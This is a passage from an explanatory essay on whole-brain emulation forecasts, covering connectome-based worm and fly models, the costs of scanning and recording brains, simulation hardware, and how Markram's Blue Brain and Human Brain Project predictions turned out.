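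Zanichelli and colleagues give an idea of how much data might be missing. They describe neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms to predict worm activity from past activity alone. The forecasts are good for about 20 seconds. In the type of network that improved most steadily, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.6. On that trend, good forecasts of around two minutes would take recordings from some 8,400 worms, which a laboratory could collect. The errors show no sign yet of levelling off. If they did level off despite far more data, that would be good evidence for Byrnes's view.

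The evidence so far suggests that the worm model lacked data rather than facing a deep obstacle, at least for responses lasting seconds. The data that fixed it came from stimulating neurons one by one in living worms and recording most of the others, which nobody can do with the 86 billion neurons in a human brain. *Connectomes*, a September 2026 review, argues that wiring shows which neurons can affect one another, but only intervention shows how strongly they do. Researchers may therefore be unable to get the missing data for a human brain unless they learn to infer these strengths from dead tissue.

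### A fly brain made of identical parts

The best evidence that such inference can work comes from the fly. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built at Berkeley with almost no information except wiring. It contains about 127,400 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, mapped in one adult female fly.

1. Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Its voltage v rests at −52 millivolts and follows dv/dt = (g − (v − v_rest)) / T, where g is the input from other neurons and T, about 20 milliseconds, sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to rest.
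2. When v reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets and stays silent for 2.2 milliseconds.
3. The spike changes the input g of each neuron downstream, in proportion to the number of synapses between them. Software that guesses each neuron's transmitter from the microscope images decides whether the change is positive or negative.
4. One number, the effect of a single synapse, applies to the whole brain. It is the only value the team tuned. The others came from earlier work on flies.
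5. All neurons start silent. The researchers make a few sensory neurons fire at a chosen rate and see which others follow.

The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the model's sugar-sensing neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one of 100 runs, so the result depended on the real wiring.

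They then checked the model against living flies. They engineered flies so that red light would switch on a chosen type of neuron, and watched whether the proboscis moved. Across 106 types, the results were:

| | Proboscis moved | Proboscis stayed put |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted movement | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted no movement | 4 | 91 |

The model was right for 101 of the 106 neuron types, or 95%. But only 14 types moved the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 types, or 87%. It is more impressive that 10 of the model's 11 predictions of movement were correct, though it missed four of the 14 types that moved the proboscis.

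Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91% agreed with experiment. Without the 106-type screen, the figure is 84%, which is probably the fairer measure of how well the model does on harder questions.

The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating strongly sweet food. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Biologists had previously thought that these neurons attracted flies to food.

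Grooming was a harder test of the model. Neurons in the antennae detect touch and make the fly clean itself. Two groups of them connect directly to the same grooming neuron, with 103 and 78 synapses. From these connections alone, one would expect both groups to activate it. In the model, only the first group activated it strongly, apparently because the second also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect. Recordings from living flies showed the same difference, but nobody had yet tested the explanation.

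### Where the simple fly model fails

The model fails to reproduce the effect of a neuron called Phantom, which makes living flies extend the proboscis. Phantom inhibits another inhibitory neuron, and in the fly this probably frees other neurons to fire. In the model every neuron is silent until something excites it, so there is no ongoing inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model would presumably also be wrong about parts of the brain that rely heavily on constant background inhibition.

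The model also got the role of a neuron called Usnea wrong. When Shiu and colleagues blocked a gene that Usnea needs for processing peptides, the flies behaved as though Usnea had been switched off. So the problem seen in the worm also affects at least some of the fly's brain.

The team left out the neurons' shapes, their different receptors, gap junctions, cells that don't spike, hunger and other internal states, and any form of learning. They expected the model's precise timing to be poor and didn't trust its absolute firing rates. According to Asterisk, the model isn't really a simulation of a fly brain, because it predicts what particular groups of neurons do but can't reproduce everything the brain does. Shiu agrees that it is extremely simplified.

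The fly result is good evidence that wiring, transmitter types and crude firing units are enough for short, inborn reflexes. The Berkeley model is at level 4 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale. The Usnea and Phantom errors show where level 4 stops working, and fixing the Usnea error means tracking chemicals, which belongs to level 6. On the roadmap's trend for ordinary computers, a fast enough machine would arrive in 2042 for level 4 and in 2087 for level 6.

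### A fly brain in a virtual body

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walks to food, stops to clean dust off itself and then eats. Futurism reported that co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross described several behaviours as driven by the emulated brain's own circuits. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account.

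The simulated brain is the Berkeley model, and the body is a published virtual fly with 87 joints in a physics simulator. The program runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, passes its output to the body, runs the body for 15 milliseconds and sends what the body touched or tasted back to the brain. Virtual dust stimulates the touch neurons in the antennae, and virtual sugar stimulates the taste neurons.

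The connection from brain to legs is the weak point. More than 1,000 neurons carry commands out of a real fly's brain, and Eon uses a handful of them. Two control steering, another sets walking speed, and others start grooming or feeding. Their signals go to separate controllers trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body, and compares the result to predicting a car's motion from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake.

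The fly's vision model runs, but Eon calls its effect "decorative" because it hardly changes what the fly does. The team hadn't yet connected the escape response to the body, and the brain still has no learning, hormones or hunger. Eon also warns against treating the fly as proof that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

Critics worry that a trained controller can make almost any simulated brain appear to control a body well. Some of them demonstrated this in 2026 by connecting a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to a virtual fly's body. They randomly assigned signals from the fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained a neural network to turn the worm's motor output into leg movements. The virtual fly walked much like a real one, even though worms have no legs. A randomly wired network could probably have replaced the simulated worm neurons.

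The case for Eon's fly is stronger than that. Its brain signals come from neurons that biologists have linked to these behaviours, and the Berkeley team had tested the feeding and grooming circuits in living flies. So the wiring partly explains when the fly grooms or eats, but explains very little about how it walks. The video adds almost nothing to the 2024 paper as evidence for emulation, though the software may be useful for testing better interfaces.

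A better interface needs the rest of the nervous system. The Berkeley model covers only the brain, but the circuits that move a fly's legs and wings lie in its nerve cord, the insect version of a spinal cord. Two maps published in 2026 include the nerve cord. The LIMES Institute's *The complete central nervous system connectome of the fruit fly* describes one of them, the Brain and Nerve Cord Connectome of an adult fly. The map shows that local circuits near the relevant body parts control much of a fly's behaviour, without a single command centre in the brain, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*.

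Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) describe the newest fly connectome, from September, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The connectome covers a male's brain and nerve cord and has 125 million connections, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. The 2025 preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types, an average of about 14 per type.

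That ratio is relevant to the hope that a brain needs only a few hundred kinds of part. The fly has thousands of cell types, although these categories may be finer than an emulation needs. The Berkeley model treated every neuron as identical and still got most of its reflexes right. Researchers can now use one animal's wiring to model the path from the senses to the muscles, and test how much of the trained controller they can remove.

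### Zebrafish and mice

Unlike the worm and the fly, the larval zebrafish is a vertebrate. It has about 100,000 neurons, most of them visible through its transparent skin. Its neurons fire spikes as ours do. Researchers can record about 80% of its brain at once, more than in any other animal, though too slowly to detect single spikes.

This has allowed them to start on an aligned dataset for almost a whole brain. They recorded activity across one larva's brain while the fish responded to various stimuli, and they are mapping the wiring of the same fish. A benchmark called ZAPBench scores how well a model predicts the fish's later activity from its earlier activity. Modellers will eventually be able to add the wiring and see how much the predictions improve, which would directly measure how far structure predicts function. In September 2025, however, Zanichelli and colleagues reported that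 software had traced the neurons in several zebrafish brains but that people were still proofreading the tracings. A whole vertebrate brain can't get a score like the worm's 92% or the fly's 91% until its map is finished. A model that used partial wiring did accurately predict activity in a smaller circuit that helps the fish control its eyes.

The best mouse dataset that matches neural activity to wiring comes from the MICrONS project. Its researchers recorded neurons in the visual cortex of a living mouse, then sliced and imaged a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The tissue contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. People had proofread only a small fraction of the neurons by 2025, so most of the wiring map still contains errors.

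The block is also only 0.2% of the mouse's brain. Many of the signals its neurons receive come from cells outside it, whose activity is missing from the model. Even a model with perfect wiring would therefore predict the block's activity imperfectly, and its score alone wouldn't show whether the missing inputs or the missing chemistry caused the errors. The fly model avoids this problem because it includes the whole brain. Projects under way aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of a mouse brain, which would still leave most inputs outside the block.

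Zanichelli and colleagues note that even the few aligned datasets usually also lack labels for the molecules that set a synapse's strength. They consider inferring function from structure an unsolved problem, and they recommend learning to do it in small animals, where researchers can check the answers, before applying it to mammals. Schons's date for a human emulation depends most on this inference. It can work for reflexes in the fly, but the mouse data don't yet show whether it works in a cortex.

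### The rules that let a brain learn

Even a perfect match between structure and activity would describe a brain at one moment. To go on behaving like its original, an emulation also needs plasticity rules. One common example concerns timing. If one neuron's spike arrives just before the next neuron fires, the synapse between them gets stronger, and if it arrives just after, the synapse gets weaker. Modellers write the strengthening half as

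Δw = A × e^(−Δt/τ)

where Δw is the change in strength, Δt is the gap between the two spikes, τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows, and A is its maximum size.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 1% and τ is 20 milliseconds. A spike that arrives 10 milliseconds early then strengthens the synapse by 0.6%, and 100 such pairings strengthen it by 83%. If the emulation's builders wrongly set A at 0.5%, the same pairings strengthen it by only 35%. Brief tests of behaviour would miss this error, because the original and the copy start out identical and their synapses diverge only as they gain experience.

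These rules are the hardest part of an emulation to measure. Detailed imaging destroys the synapse, so researchers can't image it again an hour later to see how it changed. They can watch living neurons with light microscopes, but can't see most of the molecules involved. They can also compare many synapses killed at different times, but this works only if they know what each synapse was like at the start and what has happened to it since, which they don't know in a brain. In a dish, as in djbinder's plan, they can control both, but neurons there may follow different rules.

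The rules also operate on very different timescales. Some synapses change within a fraction of a second and recover within seconds. Other changes take minutes or hours, and over days and weeks neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. An experiment that captures the fastest changes gives little information about how connections form and disappear. Sleep, stress and drugs alter the slower processes, so the rules depend on chemicals that wiring maps leave out.

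Even a first emulation would soon need all of this. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* notes that even worms can learn within a minute-long trial and keep some memories for up to a day. A worm model with fixed synapses would therefore start to go wrong within minutes of encountering anything new. A human emulation with fixed synapses would resemble H.M., the patient who couldn't form new memories.

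### Generic brains, personal brains

The plasticity problem affects the two kinds of emulation differently. The basic rules of plasticity are probably much the same in everybody, so researchers may have to work them out only once for a generic emulation, using tissue from many donors. The fly model's success also favors generic emulation, because its wiring came from one fly and its predictions were tested on others. The circuits for tasting sugar and cleaning antennae must be similar enough across flies for one fly's map to work for the rest.

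The worm and fly models cover inborn behaviour, but people learn much more of their behaviour than flies do, including how to talk, read a face and find the way home. Two people who know the word "dog" presumably store it in different synapses, so averaging their brains would probably give a brain that knows no words. A generic human emulation might therefore have to start from one person's full wiring, which would be most of the work of emulating that person. Alternatively, it could start as something like an infant's brain and learn. The plasticity rules would then have to stay accurate through years of simulated childhood, a far stricter test than any researchers have yet tried on a worm.

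Schons's late 2040s date is for a generic emulation built from many individuals' data. Pooling data is a reasonable way to learn what each type of neuron does, but it can't supply the learned connections that make an adult behave like an adult. The plan therefore probably needs either a complete map of one donor's brain or a very good theory of development. A forecaster who thinks neither will be ready by then should add years to the date, or treat it as the date for a model that reproduces reflexes and perception but not conversation.

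A personal emulation needs less from the plasticity rules at first, because the person's experience has already shaped the synapses that the scan records. If researchers can read each synapse's strength from preserved tissue, the scan captures the person's memories, and errors in the rules show up only as the copy keeps running. But the strengths must be right for that person. In the fly, Shiu and colleagues estimated the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used one value for strength per synapse across the whole brain. This is enough to predict whether a proboscis moves, but nobody has shown that it could distinguish a fly that has learned to avoid a smell from one that hasn't. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed teaching an insect something and looking for the lesson in its emulation. That test would settle the question for flies, and researchers could try it now that whole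 fly brains can be mapped.

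## Scanning, recording and computing at human scale

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's and nearly 70 million times the volume of a fruit fly's. Researchers have mapped whole fly brains but no whole mouse brain. Optimists expect the gap to close because costs and speeds have improved for decades. That argument seems reasonable for computing, doubtful for mapping, and weakest for recording living neurons.

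### Two ways to image a brain

Electron microscopes have produced every complete brain map so far. They show the thinnest branches of a neuron, but they usually image slices about 40 nanometres thick. These slices can fold, warp or go missing, which interrupts the neurons passing through them. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) estimates that the fastest electron microscope images about 0.3 cubic millimetres of brain a month. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so one microscope would take about 333,000 years.

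Expansion microscopy needs far less cutting. Light microscopes can't show details smaller than about 200 nanometres, and some parts of a neuron are 10 to 20 times smaller than that. Technicians therefore infuse the tissue with a gel like the absorbent material in nappies, then add water, which makes the tissue swell to between 4 and 24 times its original width. Light microscopes, which are faster than electron microscopes, can then photograph it. Technicians can also attach fluorescent dyes to particular proteins that electron microscopes mostly miss, such as the receptors at a synapse.

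The drawback is that tissue expanded to 4.5 times its original width takes up 91 times as much space, and a human brain expanded 24-fold could be more than 3.5 metres long. Technicians would have to cut it into blocks, and Collins and colleagues knew of no proper way to do that.

| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy (projected) |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one microscope | $500,000 | $300,000 |
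| Mouse brain, one microscope | 140 years | 4.7 years |
| Human brain, one microscope | 333,000 years | 11,400 years |
| Human brain, $100 million of microscopes | 1,667 years | 34 years |

On these figures, scanning a human brain in five years would require about 67,000 electron microscopes, costing $33 billion, or about 2,300 light microscopes, costing $700 million. Cutting the slices for electron microscopy would take another 11 years with 200 machines, or less time with more machines.

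The figures in the expansion column are projections, though. The microscope they are based on has imaged a mouse's olfactory bulb in ten days, but at twofold expansion, which was too coarse to reconstruct some dendrites and synapses. Collins and colleagues assumed that 4.5-fold expansion would fix this. The expansion method that had been used to trace all the neurons in a piece of tissue took 6.5 hours to image about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. At that speed, one microscope would need about 940,000 years to image a human brain, nearly three times as long as the electron microscope would.

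Collins and colleagues thought an electron-microscope map of a human brain unlikely "for a very long time". They thought expansion microscopy might produce one in 25 to 50 years, or roughly 2050 to 2075, but called even that highly uncertain. Schons expects a human emulation by the late 2040s, before the earliest of those dates. Koene, one of Collins's colleagues on the paper, works at the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, so the group is not hostile to the idea.

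### The price of a mouse brain

Imaging used to be much cheaper than proofreading. The 2023 mouse estimate that had discouraged Schons came from the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. Under that estimate, 20 electron microscopes would finish the imaging in five years, but proofreading would cost at least 20 times as much and could stretch the project to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years.

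By January 2026 Schons saw a path to the same map in about five years for $100 million. He gives three reasons:

- Expansion microscopy makes the imaging simpler.
- E11 Bio, a non-profit, has developed protein barcodes. Each neuron makes its own random mixture of marker proteins, which researchers stain in different colours. If two fragments of a neuron carry the same mixture, software can join them without having to follow every twist of the branch between them.
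- PATHFINDER, Google's tracing program, learned the shapes of real neurons from thousands of reconstructions that people had checked. It rejects implausible joins that a person would otherwise have to review.

The $100 million figure looks like the bottom of the range. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions and later ones in the tens of millions, because the first project has to buy the microscopes. Even after PATHFINDER's 80-fold saving, proofreading alone could cost the whole $100 million, so the barcodes have to remove most of the proofreading that remains. Schons's summary may also leave out the cost of aligning the images and tracing the neurons by computer, which E11 Bio (2024) lists as $400 million a year for two years in a chart adapted from the Wellcome report.

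Nobody has yet shown these savings on a whole mammalian brain, and earlier savings of this kind have been slow to reach real projects. Collins and colleagues describe RoboEM, a program whose makers estimated that it cost 400 times less than equally accurate human annotators. RoboEM came before PATHFINDER, and people went on proofreading. *Autoproof* (2025) reports that the software that helped with the male fly map published in 2026 found 90% of the needed joins for 20% of the effort. That is a real gain, but nearer fivefold than 80-fold. The map still took about four years, with people checking the software's work, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*. In *ConnectomeBench2* (June 2026), Brown, Farkas and colleagues still called proofreading the step that limits the speed of the whole process.

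Proofreading a human brain would be far harder. If 70 million mouse neurons take 100,000 person-years, then 86 billion human neurons take about 123 million. An 80-fold saving brings that down to 1.5 million person-years, or 10,000 people working for 150 years. Even this may be too low, because Wellcome's figure works out at just under three hours per mouse neuron, whereas Schons says a single neuron can take 40 hours or more. A human map therefore needs software that makes almost no mistakes.

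Barcodes may not help much with a human brain either. Neurons make the marker proteins from genes that researchers deliver while the animal is alive. A human donor would have to accept gene delivery throughout the brain while still alive, which is a much bigger request than donating a brain after death.

### A programme to map 2% of a mouse

The main public effort to scale up these methods is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023. Google Research, a partner in one of its 11 projects, gives the budget as $150 million. According to Schons, the program aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and build the infrastructure for a complete mouse map by 2033.

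It has had a rough start. In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two Harvard-led grants as part of a wider dispute with the university. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that the teams planned to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, about 2% of the whole, and were already building microscopes. The grants had paid out a little over $4 million the year before. ConductScience lists awards for what appear to be the same two projects in the 2025 fiscal year, so the money may have resumed. The NIH has reissued a call for proposals, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027, according to its *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*.

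So the programme continues, but it is still funding tool development. More than 150 scientists worked over seven years on the earlier MICrONS project's cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*, and by September 2024 they had made over a million corrections and still had not finished. A whole mouse brain is 500 times larger. Cancelling a few million dollars of grants can disrupt even the best-funded attempt to map 2% of a mouse brain, so forecasts that rely on smooth trends should allow for political disruption as well as physical limits.

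### How many tenfold falls?

The first worm map, in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent maps cost about $100 per neuron for small animals such as fruit flies, according to Schons, and for larval zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Mapping a human brain for $1 billion would require a further 10,000-fold drop, to about one cent per neuron.

Between 1986 and 2024 the price fell 165-fold, or about tenfold every 17 years. At that rate, four more tenfold falls would take until about 2093. The starting price for a mammal should be higher than $100, because Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. The table shows the dates for both starting prices and for larger budgets.

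| Budget for a human map | Price needed per neuron | Date, starting from $100 | Date, starting from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.01 | 2093 | 2110 |
| $10 billion | $0.10 | 2075 | 2093 |
| $100 billion | $1 | 2058 | 2075 |

These dates could easily be too late. The trend comes from two endpoints, and people traced the first worm by hand on paper prints, so nearly all the automation happened in between. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would be a hundredfold fall in six years. If that pace continued, the price would reach a cent in 2036. Imaging has recently improved about that fast. The best 2024 electron microscope that Collins and colleagues describe is 11 times as fast as the one from 2020, and about five times as fast per dollar.

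They could also be too early, because a human brain has much more tissue per neuron than a fly brain. Brain volume divided by number of neurons is about 125 cubic micrometres in a fly, 7,000 in a mouse and 14,000 in a human. If cost depends on tissue volume rather than the number of neurons, a $1 billion human map would require six tenfold cost reductions, not four. That probably overstates the problem, since fly neurons are finer and need sharper images.

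Some costs hardly depend on tracing. Collins and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would fill about 206 exabytes. Storing them on hard disks at 2023 prices would have cost $2.3 billion, which alone exceeds the $1 billion budget. One compression method shrinks such images up to 128-fold without much harm to the tracing, so the storage cost might fall to about $20 million, but only if computers can compress the images as fast as the microscopes take them.

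Schons calculates that, at current prices, a first human map would cost about $100 billion once proofreading is automatic. Yet he expects the entire first human emulation to cost tens of billions. He is therefore assuming that prices will fall several-fold by the 2040s, which they may well do.

### Recording a living brain

The gap is much wider for recordings of living neurons. Schons measures it in data points per second, the number of neurons recorded multiplied by how often each is sampled. His target is 200 samples a second.

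| | Neurons | Samples per second | Data points per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the 1980s | 5 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Best optical recordings today | 1 million | 20 | 20 million |
| Whole mouse brain | 70 million | 200 | 14 billion |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion | 200 | 17.2 trillion |

Today's best recording rate would have to rise 700-fold to record a whole mouse brain and 860,000-fold to record a human one. The rate rose 20,000-fold in about 40 years. At that pace, researchers could record a whole mouse brain in the early 2050s and a whole human brain around 2080. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* gives a slower pace, fivefold per decade, which would push those dates to the late 2060s and about 2110.

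I would not lean on any of those four dates, because more of the same equipment won't get there.

 

Brain tissue scatters light, so the million neurons recorded optically all lie near the surface. Electrodes reach deeper, but each one damages the tissue it passes through, and a typical device records at most about 1,000 cells. Optical recording also requires neurons to make a glowing protein, which in a person would again mean delivering genes throughout the brain.

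Stimulating neurons one at a time, which improved the worm models, would be slower still. At the worm experiment's pace, stimulating every neuron in a human brain once would take about 82,000 years. Researchers could stimulate many neurons at once if they were far apart, but they would still have to observe the responses.

### The argument that measurement sets the limit

A 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang at the University of Warwick centres its argument on this gap. It concerns "digital twins", models of one living person's brain that researchers keep updating with new measurements. According to the university's summary, *How close are we to building a digital copy*, Zhang and colleagues propose ranking these models by the measurements behind them instead of by how many neurons they contain. Their measurement-defined emulation scale considers how fine the measurements are, how much of the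 brain they cover, and whether researchers can repeat them as the brain changes.

By that standard a faithful human twin is far off, because mapping every synapse in a human brain is beyond present technology and budgets. As a compromise, the review recommends electron microscopy for small regions, statistical maps of cell types and circuits for larger ones, and MRI for the individual's whole brain.

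This is good advice for medicine, but a model built that way would not be a personal emulation. MRI can't show which synapses hold a memory, and statistics from other people's tissue can't supply that information. A twin is also harder to build than an emulation in one respect, because it has to follow a living brain. That rules out methods that destroy tissue, while an emulation could start from a single scan after death. The review's argument is therefore strongest against plans to copy a living person, and weaker against plans to scan a preserved brain and infer the rest.

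*From Brain Models to Executable Digital Twins*, a survey from April 2026, argues that the main challenge is now running brain models within limits of time, computing and physics, rather than building them. That makes sense for a digital twin connected to a living brain, because the twin has to keep up with the brain. An emulation doesn't have to keep pace with a living brain, so the survey gives little reason to think that computing is what holds emulation back.

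### What computers can already run

Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest possible neuron models would take about 20 GPUs, and that a human brain would take a cluster of 20,000 with one to three petabytes of memory. Companies already run larger clusters for AI.

Simulating a brain requires fast communication between chips as well as fast chips. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 GPUs, and the model ran at 1/120 of a brain's speed. Each GPU held around six million neurons, which constantly had to signal to neurons on other GPUs, so the chips spent much of their time waiting for messages from one another. Forecasts that extrapolate operations per dollar, as Sandberg's did, may therefore be too optimistic about hardware even when they get the price trend right.

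The Fudan team also had to simplify, giving its neurons an average of about 600 synapses each, a fifth to a tenth as many as real ones have. A group at the Jülich Research Centre in Germany has come closer to the real density. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that the group showed a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, or about 5,000 per neuron, could run on JUPITER, then the world's fourth most powerful supercomputer. That network matches the human cerebral cortex in size. Markus Diesmann, who leads the work, gives a fair reason for building large networks, arguing that they can do things small ones can't.

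### Why size is not fidelity

Neither model copies a particular person's brain. The Fudan team estimated its model's wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers. A scan with one-millimetre pixels divides a brain into about 1.2 million cubes, each containing tens of thousands of cells. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, the model has 47.8 trillion synapses, or about 40 million per cube. No scan can measure the strength of each synapse, so the team had to make educated guesses.

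The model still reproduced some features of a resting brain's activity and responded to visual input. But an enormous number of wirings would produce the same broad patterns, and the scan can't show which one is right. By contrast, shuffling the connection strengths in the Berkeley fly model almost abolished its feeding reflex without changing the model's size. The fly model has less than a five-hundred-thousandth as many neurons as the Fudan model.

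Thomas Nowotny, a mathematical physicist at the University of Sussex, told New Scientist that people may be able to simulate something the size of a brain without being able to simulate the brain itself. For forecasting, the Fudan and Jülich results are evidence about computers. They raise the chance that a machine will be ready when the data are, but they are almost no help in predicting when the data will be ready.

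### Which constraint binds now

In Sandberg's 2014 model, hardware was usually the last requirement to be met, but Schons and Zanichelli and colleagues now rank biological data as the main obstacle. The change is partly because the data have proved hard to get and partly because the newer work assumes simpler neurons. By Sandberg's standard, which includes the electrical state of each neuron's membranes, the 20,000 GPUs still fall short by a factor of a thousand.

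Computing power is probably not the last requirement that will be met, though. On the roadmap's slower computing trend, a thousandfold gain takes about 19 years, so a cluster of the same price would be fast enough in the mid-2040s. At past rates of progress, even a $100 billion map of a human brain won't be possible until 2058, and recording every neuron in one will come decades later, if it is possible at all. Mapping might catch up with computing if the price per neuron falls as fast as *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects. Recording has no similar prospect of catching up, so plans for a human emulation depend on inferring what neurons do from dead tissue.

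Hardware could become the bottleneck again if emulation requires more detail. A model that also tracks small molecules needs about 10²⁵ operations per second, a million times what the 20,000 GPUs provide. On the slower trend, that much computing power wouldn't be available until the mid-2060s. But such a model would also need measurements of those molecules throughout the brain, which would make the data problem worse.

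## How earlier predictions about brain simulation turned out

Most researchers now see a lack of data as the main obstacle to emulation. Fifteen years ago, some of the best-known people in the field thought they mainly needed a bigger computer, and they published dates by which they expected to have a working simulated brain. Most of those dates have passed without one. New predictions therefore deserve some skepticism, but how much depends on why the earlier ones failed, since forecasts from the same years about measuring brains were fairly accurate.

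### Markram's ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 to eventually build a biologically accurate copy of the human brain in software. In 2006 he conceded that this was more than a few years away (Fitzgerald 2006, *Mind over matter*).

At the end of his July 2009 TED talk, *A brain in a supercomputer* (Markram, 2009), Markram said it was "not impossible to build a brain" and added, "We can do it within 10 years." He said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak at TED ten years later. He gave no probability of success. Scientific American's *When Will We Be Able to Build Brains Like Ours?* quoted him in 2010 as saying "a human brain". The talk's transcript doesn't have "human" in that sentence, but he had opened by saying his mission was to build a model of the human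 brain, so the difference hardly matters.

Markram thought the equations were largely known. He said a handful of them could simulate the activity of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, on a very big computer with about a laptop's worth of power for each neuron. His team had already run a model of one small column of rat cortex.

In a 2012 Scientific American article, Markram charted the size of brain models against computer speed. The chart showed a single neuron in 2005, a column of 10,000 neurons in 2008 and a hundred columns in 2011. It projected a complete rodent brain in 2014 and a complete human brain, a thousand times larger, in 2023. That put the human brain eleven years away, compared with ten years in the 2009 forecast.

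Critics objected that nobody could measure the brain's 100 trillion synapses. Markram agreed, and said that instead of measuring them all, his team would work out the rules by which a growing brain wires itself, then have software apply those rules. This is a reasonable idea, and if it worked it could produce a generic brain, though never a particular person's. But the team would have to check the result against real brains, and most of the measurements it needed for that didn't exist.

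The article also appeared while Markram's next venture, the Human Brain Project, was competing with five others for two European Union grants of up to €1 billion each. He had made the ten-year claim three years earlier, so the timing doesn't show that he exaggerated to win the money, but such a contest favours people who promise spectacular results within the life of the grant.

### What the two projects delivered

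The Human Brain Project won one of the grants in January 2013. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* reported that many neuroscientists were in an uproar over the idea. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*, the project received €607 million, including €406 million from the EU, of the promised €1 billion. Markram lost his leadership of the project in 2015. It ended in 2023 without producing the simulated human brain on his chart.

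Whether the project failed depends on which promise one judges it by. *The Human Brain Project Hasn't Lived Up to Its Promise* describes how it became a software project that organised existing data and built simulators for other people's models. Katrin Amunts, its scientific director, replied that such an infrastructure had been part of the proposal from the outset. Tools and infrastructure were indeed among the key aims at the launch, and by that standard the project produced a lot. Its own summary, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, reports more than 3,000 publications, and the foreword to a ten-year assessment titled *Human Brain Project* describes "a paradigm shift in brain research". But the forecast of a simulated human brain by 2023 was wrong, and the project delivered a library of software instead.

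Blue Brain lasted until the end of 2024, and its goal shrank in a similar way. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* defines "mission accomplished" as overcoming most of the major obstacles to reconstructing model mouse brains semi-automatically. The final product was to be a reference model of the whole mouse brain, combining what researchers know with what they can infer. The project's *Press Resources* page gives a total of 70 million neurons modelled, about one mouse brain. So the "complete rodent brain" due in 2014 had still not been delivered a decade later, and by then the goal had become a best guess at a mouse brain.

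Markram's chart was nearly right about how many neurons computers could simulate, but his prediction of a simulated human brain was wrong. The Fudan team ran its network of 86 billion neurons in 2024, a year after his date for a human brain. But the neurons were much simpler than the ones he had in mind, and the wiring was largely guesswork. Markram could hardly claim it as a success, since he had accused IBM's Dharmendra Modha of "mass deception" and called his paper a "hoax" when Modha announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain in November 2009.

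### What the 2014 forecasters got right

Other forecasts from the same decade did much better. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) revisits a November 2014 book of essays whose editors invited readers to check its claims ten years later. Two chapters set out the Allen Institute's plans to catalogue the mouse brain's cell types, map the connections between its regions, and record how neurons in sensory areas respond to many stimuli. The institute did all of this and put the data online for free.

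Mineault concludes that a detailed roadmap with a budget and an organisation behind it can generally achieve its goals. The Human Brain Project had all three and still failed. Mineault blames its unwieldy consortium of more than 100 institutions, Markram's overpromising, and the decision to simulate details that nobody had measured and that the project never meant to measure. I think the last of these matters most for forecasting, because better management might have prevented some public quarrels but couldn't have supplied the missing facts about synapses. The Allen Institute, by contrast, promised to measure many more of the things its instruments could already measure.

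The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini, one of the book's essayists, had already argued in 2014 that putting subcellular details, most of them unknown, into a simulation of a vast circuit was unlikely to explain what the circuit computes. Mineault quotes a similar criticism from reviewers of a recent paper from the collaboration, who found its results solid but thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have produced them.

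Even the sceptics got the timing wrong. In the book's afterword, Christof Koch of the Allen Institute and Gary Marcus, one of the editors, imagined a time traveller from 2064 describing how the simulations disappointed people and lost public support in the 2020s. The backlash they foresaw came within about a year of publication, at least five years earlier than they had predicted.

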